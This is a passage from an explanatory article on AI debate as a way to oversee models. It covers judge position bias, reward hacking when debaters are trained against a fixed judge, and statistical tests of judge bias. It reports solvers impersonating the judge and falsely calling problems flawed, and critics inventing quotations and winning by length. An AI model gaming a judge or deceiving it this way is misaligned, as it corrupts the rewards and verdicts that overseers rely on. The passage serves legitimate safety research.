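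Their reversed arguments give another way to separate the two problems. If a judge changes its verdict when the order is reversed, it has chosen the same position twice. Let r be the share of pairs in which the verdict changed, and f the share of all verdicts that went to the party presented first. The judge then chose the first position both times in f − (1 − r)/2 of the pairs, and the second position both times in the remaining changed pairs.

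| Judge | Same party both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| Mistral Small | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 42% | 30% | 28% |

Nearly all of Mistral Small's verdict changes were in the same direction, which is a bias. Developers can show the judge each debate in both orders and treat a changed verdict as undecided, which leaves about two-thirds of the debates with a verdict that does not depend on position. For a sequential debate, they would have to rerun the whole debate with the speakers swapped, because the second speaker's words depend on the first's.

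GPT-5 nano's changes were split almost equally between the two directions. A judge that chose at random would pick the same party twice in half of the pairs, so two matching verdicts from this model are very weak evidence that it has understood the case. Changing the order cannot make the model more capable, so developers would need a stronger judge, easier questions, or a critic whose claims the judge can check.

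A stronger judge may still be biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in fewer than one case in five when the order of presentation changed, but it often reversed an earlier decision when a user argued against it. Asking a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the earlier decision would probably help, but switching to a larger model might not.

Adding a critic can also hide a bias. A judge that favours whoever speaks last will reject more wrong answers when the critic speaks last, so it may appear to have learned from the criticism. But it will also reject more right answers when the critic wrongly objects to them. In the three successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, the judges did not reject many more right answers, which suggests that they were using the criticism and not just siding with the critic.

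## Training debaters against a fixed judge

Most of the experiments with AI judges did not train the debaters on the verdicts. Training is a harder test of a judge, because hundreds or thousands of updates push the debaters towards whatever the judge rewards.

Suppose one solution in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that persuades the judge. Someone who reads 100 solutions before training has less than a 10% chance of seeing the phrase. If each update raises the odds of the phrase by 3%, half the solutions will contain it after about 234 updates. This can happen without the model understanding the judge or intending to deceive it.

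Reward hacking means the reward rises while correctness falls. Researchers can observe it directly only on questions with known answers. They keep those answers out of training and use them to measure its effect.

### Tracking the judge during training

The reward alone can't reveal hacking, because it also rises when a model improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the known answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

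MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

The table gives an invented example with 100 solutions early in training and 100 late in training.

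| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 70 | 65 |
| Right solutions accepted | 63 | 64 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 28 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Judge's accuracy | 87% | 71% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.32 |

An accuracy of 71% is only six points above what a judge would score by accepting every solution. The coefficient shows more clearly how little the late verdicts depend on correctness. It also falls if the judge starts rejecting correct solutions, so it can detect misleading critics as well as misleading solvers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

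### An early success with reading comprehension

After another researcher's earlier attempt found no significant gain, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about the QuALITY stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant made it more persuasive but left the judge's accuracy unchanged.

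The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, which probably helped the judge. Its replies to the opponent seem to have mattered much less, since judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two cases by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could not test whether debate training makes a model more likely to give the right answer itself.

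### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this by letting the model choose its own answer. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model is given different instructions for two roles: the solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic comments on it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the final answer is right. The judge stays fixed throughout, while training in either role changes both the solver and the critic because they are the same model.

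The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The team used half of them for training and half for testing. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so from then on a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Averaging the votes evens out only the judge's random errors.

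The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge rewarded the solver directly, with no critic. In the other, a program checked the solver's answer against the known answer, which gave a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then declined while its reward kept growing. The solver had learned to add passages in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

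With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The solver still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but its solutions late in training did not show the same hacking.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
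| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for training on known answers. The researchers describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap (2.1/4.7). The 45% is a share of that 4.7-point gain, not of the solver's errors, which fell only from 27.4% to 25.3%.

The 45% is also less certain than the gain itself, because the upper limit comes from a single training run. A run that peaked one point higher would put the figure at about 37%, and one that peaked one point lower would put it at about 57%. The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate reaches a higher peak than the judge alone. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

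Comparing peaks leaves out debate's main practical benefit. The researchers used the known answers to find the best moment in each run. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop, and without a critic could easily train past the peak into the decline.

Some of the delay in hacking might come from slower learning rather than from the critic. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. In addition, only half of each batch trained the solver's role.

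### Why a judge's weaknesses spread

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the mathematics problems. This sped up training, but the gains carried over less well to the test problems. The loss was much larger when the reward was for matching known answers than when it was for convincing the judge.

They argue that this happens because a judge tends to make the same exploitable errors on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. Impersonating the judge, for example, works on both geometry and algebra questions. They warn that a few exploitable problems in the training data could therefore strongly affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

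Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, on the theory that a right solution would expose a wrong one. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the second, the solver had to write in short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell rapidly.

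### An extra round for a weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems alone. With no critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that extra round, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round did not help the normal judge, because a single critique already kept its performance steady.

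When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used bold text, capital letters and accusations in its replies. Yet in these longer debates the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver's first solution, the only part a user would see, improved. The researchers call this a tentative sign that extra rounds help, but say they had hoped for better conduct from both debaters.

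In another test, the solver was told to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, and sometimes revealed this with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This happened both with and without a critic, so the reward was enough to override the instruction. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct, but that test was left for future work.

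### The critic that won by writing more

These results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique, with a penalty for exceeding it. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, probably because the solver received almost the same reward for right and wrong solutions, which left training with almost no signal for improving its accuracy.

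This finding matters as much as the success with short critiques. Adding an opponent created a second way to exploit the judge, and the critic quickly learned to use it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to anticipate every attack.

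The limit reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a limit of 150 words, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy held up. The researchers had told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms right solutions. It often did this early in training but rarely by the end. Instructing it instead to give the strongest evidence against every solution led to the same behaviour.

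With only 150 words, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge who could have understood a longer explanation. The judge might then accept some false solutions in the cases where it most needs help. The 250-character limit in the OpenAI debates between people had a similar drawback.

Length may not be the only obstacle. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic using the known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

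The team's post argues that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. The critic can therefore act like a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But the critic and the solver are the same model, and the team itself wants accurate rewards because a model rewarded for cheating may become more willing to cheat in general. A model rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic could carry that habit into its other work. Accuracy on mathematics problems wouldn't reveal this, and the team leaves tests for deception to future research.

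### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and this exploitation got worse during training.

A solver can still learn from a judge that is becoming less reliable, as long as right solutions receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 77% of the time. The critic then learns to make every solution look bad, and the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are now right only about half of the time, but a right solution still receives six times as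 much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour right solutions.

Both experiments therefore show that debate training can make a solver more accurate. Their results for the judge differ, and several differences in design could explain that.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their easier problems, and the judging also had little room to improve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Easy problems may also give an honest critic few real errors to find. If 95 solutions in 100 are right, a critic can win at most five debates by attacking real errors, and must mislead the judge to win more. In the Google DeepMind runs, at least a quarter of the solutions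 were wrong even at the peak, so a critic could win many more debates by finding real errors.

The Google DeepMind team also used more capable models and updated all of their parameters. But the word limit is probably the best-supported explanation, because without one the team's critic took over the debate by exploiting the judge, much as the critic trained by Wells and colleagues did. Without the limit, the two experiments' results might have differed much less.

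### Selecting the best answer instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of a debate produced the result. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, looked for a cheaper way to study the same pressure. Best-of-n selection means drawing n solutions from an unchanged model and keeping the one the judge rates highest. In a pool of N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution with rank r is selected with probability

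(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

If the judge picks its favourite from n = 10 random draws from a pool of 50, the pick is one of its ten favourites in the pool 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. If the judge's favourites are wrong, accuracy falls as n grows, as it does with too much training.

The researchers used 28 questions covering programming, formal mathematical proofs and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then select more strongly for persuasive solutions, persuasive critiques or both, and measure how this affected the share of correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and the main judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B.

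Selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on the programming questions but raised it by 20 points on the puzzles, so this kind of selection doesn't always cause hacking. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming and proof questions. Letting the solver reply helped further with programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than a debate.

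Choosing the most persuasive critiques made almost no difference to overall accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the better critics could work out an input that made the program fail. It hurt on one question where even the best critic could not do this. A follow-up in the comments reported that averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique usually added little.

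One of the published critiques led the judge to the right verdict, that a program was wrong, with an incorrect calculation. The program used a formula to predict the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching diagram. In the simplest case that exposes the error, a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. It needs one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other, for a total of five, but the formula gives six. A weak critique also gave six, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A strong critique gave four, which is also wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

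The finding that a fixed critic is good enough conflicts with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, where using a critic that did not learn worked no better than using none. The difference in methods may explain this. Best-of-n selection picks from what an untrained solver already writes, one question at a time. A solver in training can learn a trick that works on a fixed critic and use it on every question, but a critic that trains alongside the solver has a chance to respond. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that spread across questions, and that noise could have hidden a small benefit from better critiques, since stronger selection leaves fewer examples to measure.

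Selection is still a useful early warning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that choosing among 1,920 candidate programs reproduced the pattern seen in its self-play training, in which solutions became more convincing without becoming more correct. The judge ended up too generous or too harsh depending on whether it was instructed to be lenient or strict. Finding hacking in such a test is good reason to expect it in training, but finding none is much weaker evidence that training will avoid it, because training can search further.

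### Questions without checkable answers

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the answers, but debate would be most useful where nobody can check them. They expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in subjective questions, where nothing is as definite as a step in a calculation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns that success with code and logic does not show that debate will work in less clear-cut fields.

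In mathematics, the researchers could see accuracy collapse without a word limit and hold steady with one. Developers training a system to write research plans would notice critiques getting longer and the critic winning more often, but they couldn't be sure whether the judge was being fooled or the plans were bad. They would have to choose the word limit, the learning rate and the stopping point without the measurements that guided these experiments.

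The Google DeepMind team suggests training with smaller models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of known answers in such tests. The tests would still miss any bias that the two judges share.

Tests on mathematics may also understate what debate can do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Even after the critic had exposed an error, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. If the judge had to assess the reasoning itself, one confirmed error could be enough to reject a solution, as in the original argument for debate.

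Carro and colleagues write that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is an open challenge. There is no known report of a developer using debate to train a released model. The Google DeepMind team presents its work as research for future training. Today's models would judge the next generation, while people would design the rules of debate and audit the results.

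## Testing a judge for bias and correcting it

If developers train a system on work that nobody can check, they may not notice when it starts to hack the judge, so they would want evidence beforehand that the judge is impartial. Finding no bias is weak evidence if the test was too small to detect bias. It is better to decide how much bias is tolerable and show that the judge's bias is smaller than that.

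Measuring a judge's bias takes a lot of data. Suppose developers want to know, to within two percentage points, how much speaking first changes a side's chance of winning. If each person judges one debate and the sides win about equally often, the developers need about 4,800 verdicts in each order. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants in all. Even a large test covers only the features it varies, the questions it uses and the debaters as they are at the time.

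### Changing what should not matter

One kind of test changes something that should make no difference and checks whether the verdict changes. Testers usually change the order of the arguments, and Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders to even out the effect of order. Testers can also swap the labels on the two sides or give a rhetorical device first to one side and then to the other, as Liu and colleagues did.

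A judge can be tested for bias without anyone knowing the right answer. If the judge picks a different winner when the two sides speak in a different order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But this kind of test finds only the biases that someone thought to look for, and a judge can pass it by being consistently wrong. For example, a judge who distrusts every industry-funded study will reject even a sound one, whichever side speaks first.

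Testers can't easily change what a judge believes, but they can compare judges who start with opposite beliefs. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who held the true general belief about a subject were right 61.7% of the time before a debate and 70.2% after it. Those who held the false belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%. If the debate had made them all impartial, their starting belief should have made little difference to their final accuracy. The gap between the groups shrank from 42 points to 26, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, the remaining gap could be from about 6 to 45 points. Some of that gap may reflect knowledge rather than bias. For example, people who know that supersonic airliners existed may know more about their history.

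### Known answers and expert checks

When developers know the right answers, they can count the judge's mistakes. If the judges are not experts, experts can supply the answers. Bowman and colleagues used this design in 2022. It is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. The non-expert does a task with the system's help, and researchers judge the result against the expert's answer. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the non-expert should also end up with good reasons to be confident in the answer.

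High accuracy can be misleading because a judge can achieve it without checking anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever an AI system says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so the trusting judge would also be more than 90% accurate.

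They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log p₁ − log p₀

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The trusting judge gives a probability of 1 both times and scores zero, because it rewards the system equally for lying and for honesty.

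Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer without any argument, perhaps because a consultant could manipulate this judge more easily when the two exchanged messages. The experiment was small, and the dishonest arguments came from models told to argue for the wrong answer. Models that had learned to deceive might argue for wrong answers more convincingly.

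The average can also hide a problem. If the difference is +0.4 on 90 questions and −0.7 on the other 10, the average is still +0.29. Training would reward honesty on the 90 and lying on the 10, so developers need to look at the difference for each kind of question.

### Separating ability from leaning

A judge may do badly because they can't tell true claims from false ones or because they lean towards accepting or rejecting claims in general. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures these separately. It assumes that each claim strikes the judge as more or less plausible, and that true claims seem more plausible on average, although some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. The judge accepts a claim if its plausibility passes a threshold.

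Let H be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and F the share of false claims. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.4) = −0.25. The two measures are:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about −0.29. A sensitivity of zero would mean the judge could not tell true claims from false ones. The negative criterion means this judge leans towards accepting claims, and a positive one would mean leaning towards rejecting them.

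The table compares this judge with two others, assuming that half of the claims are true.

| True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |

All three judges have the same accuracy, so an accuracy score would not reveal their leanings. Correcting the first judge's leaning wouldn't improve its accuracy much. With a criterion of zero and the same sensitivity, it would accept 71% of true claims and 29% of false ones, so it would be right 71% of the time.

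A leaning that applies equally to every claim may do little harm in training. The judge in the first row rewards true claims 40 percentage points more often than false ones, and correcting its leaning would widen that gap only to 42 points. A leaning does much more harm if it depends on something a debater can change. Suppose a judge treats long claims like the judge in the first row and short claims like the one in the last. A debater with a false claim can then raise its chance of success from 20% to 40% by making the claim longer.

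If half of the test claims are long and half are short, this judge accepts 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones overall. The criterion is zero, so the judge looks unbiased. Testers have to calculate the criterion separately for long and short claims, and do the same for every other feature that might sway the judge.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges believed a GPT-4 consultant 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The same formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of +0.24, so the judges were fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones but leaned towards disbelieving the consultant.

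In a debate, testers can count how often the first speaker wins. In the detective debates that Liu and colleagues ran, the first speaker won 63% of the time when truthful and 59% when not. These rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.1 and a criterion of −0.28. The negative criterion indicates a leaning towards the first speaker, which may be partly due to differences between the stories.

### What a vote can correct

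If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. When each judge is 70% accurate, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the judges share every error, they always vote together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are wrong more often than right. If three independent judges are each right 41% of the time, about as often as the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were before the debate, their majority is right about 37% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right only about 3% of the time. Developers therefore need some evidence that judges are usually right on a kind of question before they add more judges.

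Most real panels lie between full independence and fully shared errors. *SLMJury* gives a formula for how much the errors in a panel's votes vary:

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

By one measure, K judges are equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. If the correlation is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

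Shared mistakes explain why the best three-model jury in *SLMJury* barely beat the best single judge. The researchers tried all ten three-model juries possible with their five best models, and accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%. The judges could see the reference answer, so judging without it might produce a different pattern of errors. Some of the shared mistakes may have been correct verdicts that the marking program misread because of unusual formatting.

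When three of these models criticised one another's verdicts and then revised their own, no group did better than its strongest member alone. *SLMJury* suggests that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives models little to discuss, and that one model's confident mistake can spread to the others.

### Panels that start with opposite beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested voting by people who had seen the same debate. They simulated panels by grouping verdicts that people had given independently into 72 sets of three. The table shows how often each panel's vote was right.

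| Panels of three people | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, most members held the true belief | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Majority vote, most members held the false belief | 19.4% | 41.7% |
| Majority vote, all panels | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, all panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement across all panels was statistically significant for both kinds of vote (p = .028). Individual members became 13 percentage points more accurate on average, and the majority vote became 19 points more accurate. This is about what we would expect from independent judges with accuracy near 50%, where voting magnifies a change in individual accuracy about one and a half times.

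Panels in which most members held the false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Adding more people with the same belief would probably make such a panel worse. A panel chosen to include both beliefs might do better, but nobody can check the mix without knowing which beliefs are relevant to the question.

Weighting the votes by confidence was most accurate, but it got only two more panels right than an ordinary majority vote (47 against 45), the same lead it had before the debate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer confidence weighting.

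Group discussion made almost no difference to accuracy. In another part of the experiment, 127 people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Seven switched from a right answer to a wrong one and six did the reverse, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who instead discussed it with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

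Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold the true belief and others the false one. Requiring the panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which most copies held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Discussion worked better when the models differed. In panels of seven different judges, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In the identical panels, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who were wrong. The pattern reversed in the diverse panels, where the rates were 11.1% for judges who were right and 27.8% for those who were wrong.

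The diverse judges differed in both model and persona, so either could explain the benefit. Carro and colleagues did not test voting without discussion in diverse panels, which would have been the most direct test of whether different judges cancel out each other's systematic errors. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change accuracy.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

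Discarding a judge's low-confidence verdicts can improve accuracy, but the gains soon level off. When Carro and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 75% to 85%, accuracy rose only from 74.0% to 75.0%, and just 27.6% of the verdicts remained. The filter removes many errors but leaves most questions unanswered, probably including many of the difficult ones that need oversight.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when people hear only one side. Consultancy, where a single adviser argues to the judge, raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate, while debate raised it only from 58% to 68%. A confidence threshold that works for debates could therefore let through many wrong verdicts if the opponent argued badly or missed the flaw in the other side's argument.

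### Checklists, instructions and judge training

A checklist could remind judges to look for missing evidence or changes of meaning. Among the experiments with people, Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave some participants a list of research questions. The list did not improve accuracy, but GPT-4 wrote it, and a better one might work. Google DeepMind's rule that the judge must reject unproved advanced results works like a one-item checklist, but it covers only a loophole the developers already knew about.

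Telling a lenient judge to be strict is another possible correction, but it can overcorrect. In *SLMJury*, telling the small model Phi-4-mini to be strict reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because it began to reject correct answers. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy by ten points. Neither instruction changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts by more than 0.2 points. Developers would have to measure an instruction's effect on the particular judge they plan to use.

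Training the judge is more promising, at least where right answers are available to train it on. A follow-up to the 2018 image experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compared fixed judges with judges trained on what the debaters or consultants showed them. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was barely better than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random parts of the image. With trained judges, debate and consultancy were about equally effective. This suggests that training a judge can provide some of the same protection as an opponent, but the results may not carry over from images to arguments in words.

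### What the UK's research programme proposes

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda for reducing systematic error in human supervision, covers many of the same questions. It presents them as open problems and reports no results of its own. The table lists several of its proposals alongside the evidence so far.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Weight judges by their confidence | Slightly better than majority voting in panels formed after the experiment |
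| Let judges discuss before deciding | No gain for people; a gain for diverse AI panels in one experiment |
| Give judges AI assistants | GPT-4's research guidance did not improve accuracy |
| Give judges more time to reflect | Longer sessions did not fix the early OpenAI debates, but nobody compared different times directly |
| Repeat cross-examination with people | Small trials at OpenAI without a statistical comparison |
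| Run prover-estimator debate with people | Untested when UK AISI set out the programme |
| Make small changes to a debate and see whether the result is stable | UK AISI knew of no earlier work |

The programme also covers people who audit an AI system's actions for sabotage. If nearly everything they see is harmless, they may stop paying attention and miss the rare act of sabotage. UK AISI wants researchers to measure this problem and look for remedies.

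The fund that supports the programme also covers other work on AI safety, and in 2025 it awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The basic questions are still open. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures and how to correct its biases. They planned to spend part of the workshop deciding which experiments would be most useful.

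### Where testing runs out

Most of these tests need known answers, which are missing where oversight matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that developers who train a system on easier tasks must predict how it will behave on harder ones, because they can't evaluate the harder work directly. Developers who test a judge on easier questions face the same problem.

The best reply is to make the test questions as similar as possible to the real ones. UK AISI wants problem sets that resemble those in automated AI research and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or even worse. If a judge fails on such problems, developers have good reason not to trust it on the real ones. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real questions may differ in a way that nobody noticed. Developers can still test the judge for bias on the real debates by changing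 their order or wording, since this doesn't require known answers.

A judge who passes the test before training may still fail afterward, because the debaters change and may find weaknesses that the first test missed. Even the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified, a critic who is better than the judge at spotting errors and a judge who checks the criticism, may hold before training and fail later. Developers can repeatedly test the judge on the debaters' newest arguments, have other people or models look for ways to fool it, and retrain it when it fails. These steps reduce the problem but don't remove it, because debaters can discover a new trick between tests and retraining requires answers that the developers trust.

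The remaining objection is that certifying a judge requires a better judge, who would also need certifying. This objection applies to Irving's assumption that a judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. As he suggested, a team with more expertise and time can serve as the better judge. The team doesn't have to be fast enough to supervise training, but it may share the ordinary judge's biases. Developers can also deliberately put an error into a piece of work and see whether the judge notices it, since they already know the error is there.

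Some chains of judges end in something other than a judgement, such as running a program, checking a formal proof by computer, or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Questions about values usually have no such end point. If people disagree about whether a policy is fair, a test can show that a judge gives the same answer when the speakers change places, but it can't show that the answer is right.
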